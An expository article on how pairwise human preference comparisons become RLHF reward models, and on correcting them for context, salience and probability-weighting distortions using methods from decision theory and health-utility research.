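# Correcting human preference comparisons for context and salience effects in reward modelling

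## How pairwise choices become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that people judge to be good. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good output, such as a clear explanation or a reply with the right tone. People usually give their judgments through pairwise comparisons, in which a person, called an annotator, sees two outputs and picks one. A separate model, called a reward model, learns from many of these choices to score any output, and developers then use the scores to train the system.

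Turning pairwise choices into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption is that each option has a fixed utility, a number for how much a person values it, and that each choice reflects the two utilities plus random noise. Research on human choice gives reason to doubt this, because judgments also depend on what stands out in a comparison and what else the person has in mind. Correcting for these effects means recovering the utility the person would have expressed without them.

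People were putting human wants on one scale long before machine learning. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the practice from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures to Frank Ramsey's work on probability in 1931. The paper also notes that RLHF inherited mathematics that reinforcement learning took from control engineering, where a given action in a given state always earns the same reward. This assumption fits human preferences poorly because they drift.

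### Collecting the comparisons

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling its answers and scoring each with the reward model.

The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to say which was better. They could also call the clips equal or impossible to compare, and pairs they called impossible to compare were left out of the data.

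*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, extended the method to written answers across a wide range of tasks. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to a prompt at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, which gave six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The record "A beat B" could therefore come from a screen that also showed seven other answers, but the pair did not include any information about them.

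*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent public example, with 40,476 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and each wrote a sentence or two of justification. Guidelines told them what to look for, such as whether computer code contained enough comments. Developers often simplify fine scales like this one before training. In the textbook's chapter on preference data, Lambert describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that the researchers still reduced to a yes-or-no signal for the reward model. Lambert adds that the winning answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternatives shown.

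### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives the chance that a person picks A over B as

P(A over B) = σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here u is utility, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal utilities give 50%.

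Suppose an annotator compares two answers to the same question. Answer A scores 7 for accuracy and 5 for presentation, and answer B scores 6 and 8. On reflection, the annotator puts a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on presentation. Then u(A) = 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6 and u(B) = 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4. With β = 1, the difference of 0.2 gives A a 55% chance of being chosen. The order depends on the weights. At 0.75 and 0.25, both answers have a utility of 6.5.

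The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the utility difference governs the choice. At β = 5, A wins 73% of the time, and at β = 20, 98%. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) used this formula to build simulated annotators in *B-Pref*. An annotator with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with infinite β always picks the better option. They also included a separate probability of making a mistake. Christiano and colleagues had similarly assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because lapses of attention don't become rarer when the right answer is obvious.

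β cannot be estimated from choices alone, because only the product of β and the utility difference enters the formula. For example, a 55% win rate fits β = 1 with a gap of 0.2 as well as it fits β = 2 with a gap of 0.1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the common practice amounts to setting β to 1, and that estimating it requires a calibration reward, meaning some options whose value is already known. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the inferred rewards.

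For training, engineers take a language model and attach a small extra layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. For each comparison they compute the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

and adjust the network to make the average loss small. If the current scores are 6.6 for A and 6.4 for B, a pick for A costs 0.60 and a pick for B costs 0.80. When 55% of picks favour A, the average is lowest at a gap of exactly 0.2, the gap that predicts 55%. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and stresses what it leaves open: adding the same constant to every answer's score for a given prompt changes nothing. The data can recover the 0.2. They cannot recover 6.6 and 6.4.

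### What the formula takes for granted

The most basic assumption is that each option has a single utility, which combines accuracy, presentation and everything else and stays the same from one comparison to the next. Lambert's 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* connects this to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, under which preferences that satisfy a few axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) fit a single utility function. Lambert thinks essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, partly because preferences depend on context and framing. This is a teacher's summary rather than a measurement, and experiments would have to establish how much the violations damage the scores, which may be only a little.

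The model also requires that the relative chance of picking A or B does not depend on what else is available. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states this condition as Luce's choice axiom. In the standard counterexample, a traveller is indifferent between a car and a red bus, and then a blue bus is added that differs only in colour. Intuitively, the traveller should still choose the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time, but the axiom implies a third for each option. A Bradley–Terry comparison covers only two options, but the axiom still matters wherever the annotator saw a third answer or had one in mind.

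Then there is consistent ordering across pairs. Choice researchers grade it with three conditions, each of which applies when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: A beats C at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: A beats C at least as often as the smaller of the other two rates.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: A beats C at least as often as the larger of the two.

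Suppose a third answer, C, has a utility of 6.0. With β = 1, A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Weak transitivity requires A to beat C at least 50% of the time, moderate transitivity at least 55%, and strong transitivity at least 60%. Bradley–Terry predicts a rate of exactly 65%, because the odds multiply along the chain (1.22 × 1.49 = 1.82). Fang and colleagues explain that any model in which the outcome depends on a utility difference satisfies the strong condition. If a group of annotators met only the moderate condition, their choices would still give a consistent ranking of the answers, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores would reproduce their choice rates. Cyclic preferences, as in rock–paper–scissors, violate even the weak condition.

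Bradley–Terry is still appealing because it needs few parameters. Ten answers make 45 pairs, each with its own win rate, and the model describes all 45 rates with nine numbers. Its failures are also hard to detect in practice, because checking transitivity requires three answers to the same prompt, and some datasets, like the one Wang and colleagues built, have only two.

Finally, the usual loss treats comparisons as independent, with no annotator effects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the model's assumptions and notes that they often don't hold in practice.

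### Random error and systematic tilt

Noise alone is manageable because it averages out over many annotators. Suppose 100 annotators compare A and B, and each picks A with probability 55%. The share who pick A will typically be within about five percentage points of 55%, so B will win the majority about one time in seven. With 10,000 annotators, the typical error is half a point, and B has almost no chance of winning the majority.

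Now suppose that something about the comparison moves ten percentage points of choices from A to B. The cause does not matter yet.

| Comparisons | Share picking A, random error only | Share picking A, with the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| 10,000 | 55% ± 0.5 | 45% ± 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 55% ± 0.05 | 45% ± 0.05 |

Adding participants shrinks the error bars in both columns, but in the right-hand column the fitted gap is −0.2 instead of the correct 0.2. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, and this wrong ranking becomes more certain as the data grow.

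In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the general result that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus an average distance between the choice probabilities in the data and those the model predicts. Minimising the loss therefore makes the model match the data's probabilities, or come as close as a Bradley–Terry model can. This holds whether the probabilities came from considered judgment or from eye-catching headings.

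Random answering of the kind that Christiano and colleagues allowed for slightly shrinks the fitted gap but doesn't change the order. If a tenth of picks are coin flips, A's share falls from 55.0% to 54.5% and the fitted gap from 0.20 to 0.18. β can't explain the tilt either. As long as β is positive and A has the higher utility, the formula never puts A's chance of being picked below 50%, so if A is consistently picked 45% of the time, the fitted model gives B the higher utility.

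### Context, salience and the evoked set

Machine-learning papers often use "context" to mean the prompt, as Pukdee and colleagues do. In the study of choice, it means the circumstances of the comparison, including the other options, the wording of the instructions, the order of presentation, and the examples an annotator has just seen. The reward model r(x, y) takes the prompt as an input but not these circumstances, so it can account for how a good answer to a medical question differs from a good answer to a request for a poem, but not for how the comparison was made.

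A context effect occurs when the choice between two options changes with the circumstances, even though the options stay the same. For example, annotators might favour A when it appears on the left but B when A appears on the right.

Salience is the degree to which an attribute stands out in a comparison and so gets extra weight. Suppose A is one point better on accuracy and B is three points better on presentation. An annotator may notice B's tidy layout at once but its factual slip only after some checking, and so give presentation more weight than the 0.2 it would get on reflection. A weight above 0.25 puts B ahead. In formal theories of salience, the weights depend on the size of such contrasts.

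The evoked set is the collection of options a person has in mind when choosing, including remembered or expected ones that are not shown. Two annotators comparing the same two answers can therefore have different evoked sets. One who has spent the morning reading well-formatted answers may count A's plain paragraphs against it, while one who has just read a batch of messy answers may not.

### Where a correction can act

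Correction can start during collection, before any distortion enters the data. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three verdicts that agreed most closely, and they discarded the pair if even those three were far apart. This removes careless outliers but not a distortion that most annotators share, since those annotators will agree with one another.

Randomizing which side each answer appears on turns position bias from a systematic error into noise. Suppose the answer on the left gains 0.3 in apparent utility. A then wins 62% of the time when it is on the left and 48% when it is on the right. If the sides alternate, A wins 55% of the time on average, almost exactly its rate without position bias. This works because position isn't tied to either answer. Shuffling can't remove the effect of B's eye-catching layout, because the layout stays with B on either side.

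An analyst can also correct for these effects in the choice model, the formula that links utility to choices. Fang and colleagues describe extensions of Bradley–Terry that add a term for circumstances, such as home advantage in sport. The analyst could estimate a "shown first" advantage in the same way, then leave it out when scoring answers. This requires a dataset that records the order and in which each answer appears in both positions often enough to separate the effect of position from the answer's utility. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead proposes letting β vary between comparisons and lowering it where a cognitive bias is likely. A comparison with a lower β has less influence on the scores, and one with β = 0 has none. This limits the harm from a suspect choice but does not show what the annotator would have chosen without the bias.

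The remaining place to correct for these effects is the training loss, which determines how much each comparison counts and what else is penalised. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained with a scaled loss that gives a "much better" verdict more influence than a "slightly better" one. A developer could also reduce the influence of comparisons that look distorted, or penalise scores that rise with length or formatting. These changes are cheap to try because they need no new annotators. But the developer needs some outside knowledge of which comparisons or features to distrust, because a reward model that accurately reproduces a 45% win rate for A has a low loss regardless of what caused that rate.

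## Laboratory methods for measuring utilities and decision weights

Researchers who study choices between gambles set the probabilities themselves, so, unlike the developer of a reward model, they know how much weight each outcome should get. They can compare this with the weight people actually give it. Medical researchers use such gambles to measure how bad an illness is. Their standard methods gave conflicting numbers, and some researchers traced the conflict to distorted weights and tried to correct for the distortion.

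Most of these methods start from expected utility theory, which multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

### The standard gamble and the certainty equivalent

Suppose a doctor wants to know how a patient values life with a chronic illness, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. In the standard gamble, also known as the probability-equivalent method, the patient chooses between living with the illness for certain and a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills the patient. Most people would accept the treatment at p = 0.99 and refuse it at p = 0.10, so the doctor varies p until the patient finds the two options equally good. Under expected utility theory, the utility of living with the illness equals p at that point. If the patient is indifferent at p = 0.85, for example, the utility is 0.85 × 1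 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85.

The certainty-equivalent method keeps the gamble fixed and varies the sure option. A person considers a 50% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, and names the sure amount that would be just as good. The analyst sets u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, so an answer of $42 implies that u($42) = 0.5. The sure amount the person names for a 50% chance of $42 then has a utility of 0.25, and the amount they name for an even gamble between $42 and $100 has a utility of 0.75.

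Both methods assume that a 50% chance has a decision weight of exactly 0.5. Suppose this person's utility is proportional to the money, but a 50% chance gets a decision weight of 0.42. The person will still say $42, and the analyst will assign it a utility of 0.5 instead of its true 0.42, wrongly concluding that the person's utility is curved.

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, distorts the standard gamble further. A patient who takes the illness as the starting point sees full health as a gain and death as a loss. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, a patient whose true utility is 0.72 will accept the gamble only if the chance of success is at least 85%. In the certainty-equivalent question, the same patient may see every outcome as a gain over nothing, so loss aversion has no effect. The two methods should give the same utility,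 but will then give different ones. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) cites an earlier study in which the utility of a single health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the procedure.

### Prospect theory's value and weighting functions

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. It describes how people choose between gambles and makes no claim about how they should. Its value function measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point:

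v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

When α is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The parameter λ measures the strength of loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated it at 2.25 in 1992.

The weighting function turns a probability into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.61 for gains, written w+, and 0.69 for losses, written w−. For gains, this gives a 5% chance a weight of 0.13, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 95% chance 0.79. People with these weights overweight unlikely outcomes and underweight near-certain ones. Oliver (2003), in *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble*, notes that the experiment had 25 respondents and used gambles for money, which matters because health researchers later used the estimates.

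When both outcomes of a gamble are gains, the better one gets weight w+(p) and the worse one gets 1 − w+(p). When one is a gain and the other a loss, separate functions determine their weights, which need not add up to one. Salience theories explain these weights differently.

### The trade-off method

An analyst who doesn't know a person's weighting function can ask questions in which the weight cancels out. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, tested this approach on 54 students and medical residents. The participants imagined that they had one of two diseases, without knowing which, and had to choose between two operations at once. Each operation would give them a certain number of years in normal health:

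| | If it is disease 1 | If it is disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common operation | 5 years | 6 years |
| New operation | 2 years | Y years |

Each participant filled in the value of Y that made the operations equally good. That value, x₁, then replaced the 6 in the table, and the participant gave a new Y, x₂. Two more rounds produced x₃ and x₄.

Let s be the decision weight of disease 2, so that disease 1 has the weight 1 − s. The first answer implies

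s·u(x₁) + (1 − s)·u(2) = s·u(6) + (1 − s)·u(5),

which rearranges to

s·[u(x₁) − u(6)] = (1 − s)·[u(5) − u(2)].

The second answer gives the same equation with x₂ and x₁ in place of x₁ and 6:

s·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − s)·[u(5) − u(2)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal too. Dividing by s leaves

u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(6).

The steps from 6 to x₁, from x₁ to x₂, and so on are therefore equal in utility. The derivation does not require s to equal the true probability of disease 2. A person with linear utility would give equally long steps in either case, of 3 years at s = 0.5 and 4.5 years at s = 0.4.

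The weight must stay the same from question to question. Under prospect theory it does, as long as disease 2 always brings the longer life and every outcome falls on the same side of the reference point. The sequence therefore starts at 6, just above the 5 in the other column. Because s can take any positive value, the researchers didn't need to state a probability. Participants knew only that about 66% of older patients with these symptoms had disease 1, and that the figure was probably lower for people their age.

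The average answers among the 41 participants in the final analysis were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. With u(6) = 0 and u(31.5) = 1, the utilities of 11.3, 17.0 and 23.1 years are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. If expected utility were correct, the certainty-equivalent method would have given the same three values, but it gave 10.1, 15.2 and 21.4 years. The standard gamble, which 20 participants also answered, was much further off, with average probabilities of 0.54, 0.70 and 0.88 where expected utility predicts 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

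Wakker and Deneffe repeated the exercise with investments whose return depended on an election. The standard-gamble answers were closer to the prediction, at 0.36, 0.56 and 0.79, and the certainty equivalents no longer differed significantly from it. With the trade-off method, however, utility curved similarly for money and for years of life. They concluded that people's extra caution about life came from distorted weights, and suspected that having to answer with a probability also drew attention to the probabilities. The trade-off questions always came first because the later questions reused their answers, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the gap between methods.

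### Reading off decision weights

Once an analyst has outcomes with known utilities, a second round of questions can measure the weights. Abdellaoui (2000), in *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, combined the two steps. Take a sequence from x₀ to x₄ with utilities 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. The person names the probability p at which x₂ for certain is as good as a gamble that pays x₄ with probability p and x₀ otherwise. Then

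u(x₂) = w(p)·u(x₄) + (1 − w(p))·u(x₀), so 0.50 = w(p).

If the answer is p = 0.60, a 60% chance has a decision weight of 0.50. Repeating the question for x₁ and x₃ gives the probabilities with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The analyst doesn't have to assume a formula for either curve. In methods that fit both formulas at once, a wrong assumption about the shape of the utility curve also biases the estimated weights.

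Abdellaoui applied the method to money, with separate questions for gains and losses. Utility was concave for gains and convex for losses, as prospect theory predicts. The same change in probability mattered more near 0% or 100% than in the middle, and the weights were higher for losses than for gains. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe Abdellaoui's median weighting parameters as comparable to Tversky and Kahneman's. This agreement is good evidence for the general shape of the weighting curve, since Abdellaoui's method did not impose that shape.

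Read in the same way, Wakker and Deneffe's averages imply that a decision weight of 0.50 belongs to a probability of 0.70 for years of life but only 0.56 for money. This reading ignores loss aversion, which would also raise the stated probabilities if participants saw the sure option as their starting point. The trade-off method can't be used to check this, because it measures utility for gains and losses separately, not how much more a loss weighs than a gain. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007) set out to measure the two together in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2008) developed a shorter procedure, based on certainty equivalents, in *A tractable method to measure utility and loss aversion under prospect theory*. With another co-author, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2016) introduced a method that also works when probabilities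 are unknown. In their experiment, utility and loss aversion were the same whether or not people knew the probabilities.

### A formula for correcting the standard gamble

Trade-off interviews with every respondent take too long for most surveys. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposed asking the ordinary questions and then correcting the answers using prospect theory's average parameters.

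For the standard gamble, they assume that the patient takes the illness, with unknown utility U, as the reference point. Full health is then a gain of 1 − U and death a loss of U. The patient is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w+(p)·(1 − U) = λ·w−(1 − p)·U.

Solving for U gives the correction:

U = w+(p) / (w+(p) + λ·w−(1 − p)).

For a stated probability of 0.85, Tversky and Kahneman's parameters give w+(0.85) = 0.654 and w−(0.15) = 0.217. With λ = 2.25, the corrected utility is 0.654 / (0.654 + 0.488) = 0.57. Both parts of the correction contribute:

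| Distortion removed | Utility of the illness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Loss aversion only | 0.72 |
| Probability weighting only | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.57 |

Like any correction to preference data, the formula depends on a judgment about what counts as an error. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker use prospect theory to describe how people answer and expected utility to decide what would be best for them, which makes loss aversion a distortion. Someone who thinks dread of a loss is a legitimate part of what a patient values would not correct for it, and would give the illness a utility of 0.75 instead of 0.57.

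In the published data, 48 participants each answered trade-off, certainty-equivalent and standard-gamble questions. Corrections based on prospect theory removed the discrepancy between the certainty equivalents and the standard gamble. These corrections used parameters from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, rather than parameters fitted to the new data.

### How far the correction reconciles different methods

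Later results are more mixed. Wakker and Deneffe's averages allow a rough check, because the trade-off method gives a benchmark for the same outcomes. Putting their standard-gamble averages through the formula, again with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, gives the following:

| Trade-off utility | Years of life: stated | Years of life: corrected | Money: stated | Money: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
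| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The same parameters roughly halve the average error in the experiment on years of life, from 0.20 to 0.09, but double it in the one on money, from 0.07 to 0.15. The exact figures are unreliable because correcting an average can give a different result from averaging individual corrections.

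Bleichrodt and colleagues ran a more thorough test in 2007, in which 65 economics students valued two health states with five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. In three of the methods, the students compared a sure outcome with a gamble, as in the standard gamble. In the other two, they compared two gambles. Each health state came with three lifespans, which gave 60 pairwise comparisons between methods.

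Under expected utility with linear utility for lifespan, 44 of the 60 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the largest gap between median utilities was 0.39. Prospect theory reduced the count to 33 with the 1992 parameters and to 15 with parameters fitted to each participant. The researchers chose the fitted parameters to make the methods agree, so some improvement was inevitable. The fitted values suggested weaker distortions than Tversky and Kahneman had found, with a median λ between 1.5 and 2.1. The 1992 parameters did worst on the method that used probabilities between 0.10 and 0.20, which these students seem to have overweighted less than usual.

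Bleichrodt's *Probability Weighting in Choice under Risk* reports another experiment, which compared one-stage gambles with two-stage gambles that should have led to the same utilities. The utilities differed, and correcting for the usual probability weighting curve widened the gap.

Oliver looked at whether the standard gamble agrees with itself. Suppose a person values 20 more years of life at 0.8 and 10 more years at 0.6, on a scale from immediate death to 40 years. If the bad outcome of the gamble changes from death to 10 years, the person should now accept a 50% chance of 40 years in place of a certain 20, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. A person who instead insists on 70% implies a value of 0.88 for the same 20 years. Oliver asked 30 respondents ten such questions and tried several corrections:

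| Correction | Significant inconsistencies, out of 7 tests |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Probability weighting within expected utility | 5 |
| Prospect theory, weighting only | 5 |
| Prospect theory, weighting and loss aversion | 3 |
| Prospect theory, loss aversion only | 1 |
| Prospect theory, loss aversion plus weighting of extreme probabilities | 6 |

With 30 respondents, a test can easily miss a real inconsistency. Even perfect consistency would not prove that the utilities are right, since a method can make the same error every time. But the pattern fits the 2007 results, in which prospect theory helped most when one option was a sure outcome. The loss aversion part of the correction looks more dependable in health questions than the part that uses probability weights estimated from money.

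Experimenters can also change the question instead of correcting the answers. In the 2007 study, the two methods that compared gambles with gambles agreed with each other under expected utility, at least when the analysis treated utility as linear in lifespan. Bleichrodt and Schmidt, in *A Context-Dependent Model of the Gambling Effect*, propose that people depart from expected utility only when the options include both a sure outcome and a risky one. In this model, the sure outcome causes the context effect, and an experimenter can avoid it by offering only gambles.

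### Chained errors, incentives and differences between people

In the trade-off method, each answer becomes part of the next question, so errors accumulate. If every answer has an independent error of the same typical size, the typical error in the ninth value is three times that in the first, because the sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. Wakker and Deneffe recommend checking the sequence with a second pair of reference outcomes, such as 0 and 2 years instead of 2 and 5. In their experiments, 16 of 81 participants took the shortcut of adding the same amount at every step, which produces the same answers as linear utility.

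Chaining also gives participants a reason to misreport when the stakes are real. If one randomly chosen question will be played out for money, a participant who exaggerates x₁ gains because the next question offers a larger prize. Experimenters can avoid this by fixing all the questions in advance. *Explaining the BDM* describes a family of payment schemes that amount to a list of choices between two options. The experimenter draws one choice at random and carries out the participant's answer. Answering truthfully is then in participants' interest as long as they never choose a gamble that is worse in every respect, even if they don't follow expected utility. This guarantee doesn't cover the whole sequence when earlier answers determine later questions. Health researchers can't use such payments because they can't give participants extra years of life as a prize.

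Differences between people are a bigger problem for any formula with average parameters. Bleichrodt and colleagues report that estimates of λ for the middle half of their participants spanned about 1.5 on average. With λ = 1.25, a stated 0.85 becomes 0.71, and with λ = 2.75 it becomes 0.52. The average correction may therefore be adequate for a group's mean but badly wrong for most of its members.

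### Large datasets and adaptive questions

Newer studies ask many questions instead of a few carefully chosen ones, or use a computer to select each question. In *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected choices on roughly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks that were constrained to the structure of a given theory but learned the utility and weighting curves from the data. Networks that valued each gamble separately, as prospect theory does, predicted choices less well than networks that could also take the other gamble into account when valuing each one. The most accurate interpretable model switched between different utility and weighting curves depending on the pair of gambles.

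That result weakens the case for a universal correction. If the weighting curve changes with the comparison, parameters fitted to one set of gambles may fail on another, even for the same people. Better predictions of choices also don't provide a correction, because a network can learn how the second gamble affects the valuation of the first without identifying which of the resulting valuations the person would endorse.

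Adaptive methods aim to make interviews less time-consuming. In *Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations*, Bertani, Diecidue and colleagues simulated people who choose according to the weighting functions that Abdellaoui had estimated, then used their procedure to recover those functions step by step. Simulation is a fair test of efficiency because the true curve is known, but it can't show how well the procedure works when real people don't follow such a curve.

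### Applying these methods to AI outputs

The correction formula requires a stated probability p, but comparing two chatbot answers involves no gamble and so provides no such p. The share of annotators who pick an answer can't be used instead, because a 55% win rate is a frequency across choices, whereas the 0.85 in the standard gamble is the probability at which one person is indifferent.

The trade-off method is a closer fit, because it began as a way to value options with several attributes. Wakker and Deneffe point out that attribute weights play the same mathematical role there as probabilities do in a gamble. In the earlier example, answer A scored 7 for accuracy and 5 for presentation, and answer B scored 6 and 8. An experimenter could ask how accurate an answer with a presentation score of 5 would have to be to match B. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on presentation, the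 reply would be 6.75. Repeating the question with B's accuracy raised to 6.75 would give 7.5. If eye-catching headings shifted the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, the two replies would be about 7.3 and 8.6. The steps are even in both cases, so the experimenter would correctly infer that utility is linear in accuracy despite the change in weights.

But the method cancels the weight, which the developer needs to know here because raising the weight on presentation from 0.2 to 0.3 is enough to put B ahead of A. In a gamble, the analyst can replace the distorted weight with the stated probability. There is no stated value for how much presentation ought to count, so the correct weight would have to come from another source, such as the annotator's considered judgment or the developer's guidelines.

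Measurement is another obstacle, because developers cannot adjust an answer's accuracy from 6 to 6.75 the way an experimenter adjusts a number of years. The trade-off method works with outcomes that have no natural units, but it requires a set of answers fine-grained enough to include one that makes the annotator indifferent. The standard gamble requires only a fine scale of probabilities. A developer could ask whether an annotator would rather receive answer B for certain or take an 85% chance of A and otherwise get a much worse answer, C. Repeating the question with different probabilities would place B on a scale between C and A, which a single pairwise comparison cannot do. However, each answer would require its own series of choices, and the sure option would introduce all the distortions described above. Some developers instead build prospect theory's value function into the training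 loss, which leaves the annotators' choices unchanged.

Comparing methods carries over most easily to reward modelling, since it requires neither probabilities nor attribute scores. The same annotators could judge the same answers in pairs, on a rating scale and through gambles, and any systematic disagreement would reveal a distortion in at least one method. Ratings are easy to collect, but Wakker and Deneffe warn that a 0–100 rating may be any increasing transformation of the utility that governs choice, so a ten-point gap may represent different utility differences at 20 and at 80. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, are more optimistic about direct judgments. They compared people's reports of how strongly they preferred one sum of money to another with utilities derived from gambles, and argue that the two can be reconciled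 if the analyst uses prospect theory to interpret the gambles.

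## Formal theories of salience and evoked sets

The trade-off method works even if a weight is distorted, as long as the weight stays the same across questions. Economists who study salience think it often changes. In their theories, the weight on a payoff or an attribute depends on how that payoff or attribute compares with whatever else the person sees or has in mind, so the weights can change between occasions even when the two options are the same. The theories give numerical predictions, but they differ on which way the weights move.

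### Salient payoffs in gambles

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, began with choices between two lotteries. They list every combination of payoffs that could occur, call each combination a state, and assign it a salience. One formula they use is

s(x, y) = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ),

where x and y are the payoffs of the two lotteries in that state and θ is a small positive constant. Other formulas would do, provided they have three properties:

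- Ordering: a state is more salient when its payoffs are further apart, in the sense that the interval between them contains the other state's interval.
- Diminishing sensitivity: adding the same amount to two positive payoffs makes the state less salient. The gap between $10 and $20 stands out more than the gap between $1,010 and $1,020.
- Reflection: turning all the gains into losses leaves the order of salience unchanged.

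The decision maker ranks the states by salience, multiplies the probability of the most salient state by δ, the next by δ², and so on, then rescales the results to sum to one to get the decision weights. The parameter δ lies between 0 and 1. When δ = 1, the decision weights equal the probabilities, and as δ falls, the most salient state receives more of the weight.

The main test case is a paradox that Maurice Allais described in 1953. People choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 0.33, $2,400 with probability 0.66 and nothing with probability 0.01. Most take the sure money, although the gamble is worth $2,409 on average. With δ = 0.5 and θ close to zero, the theory gives:

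| Gamble pays | Sure option pays | Probability | Salience | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2,400 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| $2,500 | $2,400 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.485 |
| $2,400 | $2,400 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.485 |

The weighted value of the gamble is $2,378, so the person prefers the sure $2,400. Removing the 66% chance of $2,400 from both options leaves one lottery that pays $2,500 with probability 0.33 and another that pays $2,400 with probability 0.34. The most salient state is now the one in which the riskier lottery pays $2,500 and the other pays nothing, and most people do switch to the riskier lottery. Under expected utility they shouldn't, because both options lost the same thing.

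Prospect theory also explains the switch, but with a fixed curve in which a given probability of the better outcome always gets the same weight. In the salience account, the 1% chance gets a weight nearly three times its probability because $0 looks so bad next to $2,400. An equally unlikely payoff that did not stand out could get a weight below its probability. If the salience account is right, a correction with fixed weighting parameters will work for some gambles and fail for others, which is roughly what happened to the health researchers.

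### From gambles to goods

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013) extended the idea to ordinary purchases in *Salience and Consumer Choice*. Attributes replace states, and each attribute of a good is compared with a reference level ā, the average of that attribute over the available goods. Their example of a salience function is

s(a, ā) = |a − ā| / (a + ā).

Ordering and diminishing sensitivity carry over. The theory adds the assumption that multiplying a and ā by the same number leaves salience unchanged, so salience depends only on their ratio. A price 20% above average is therefore as salient for a pencil as for a car.

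Without distortion, a good of quality q and price p, both in dollars, has utility q − p. If quality is salient, the weight on quality rises from 1 to 2/(1 + δ) and the weight on price falls from 1 to 2δ/(1 + δ). If price is salient, the weights are swapped. As δ approaches zero, only the salient attribute counts, much as in statistical models where only the few most salient features of a pair affect the comparison.

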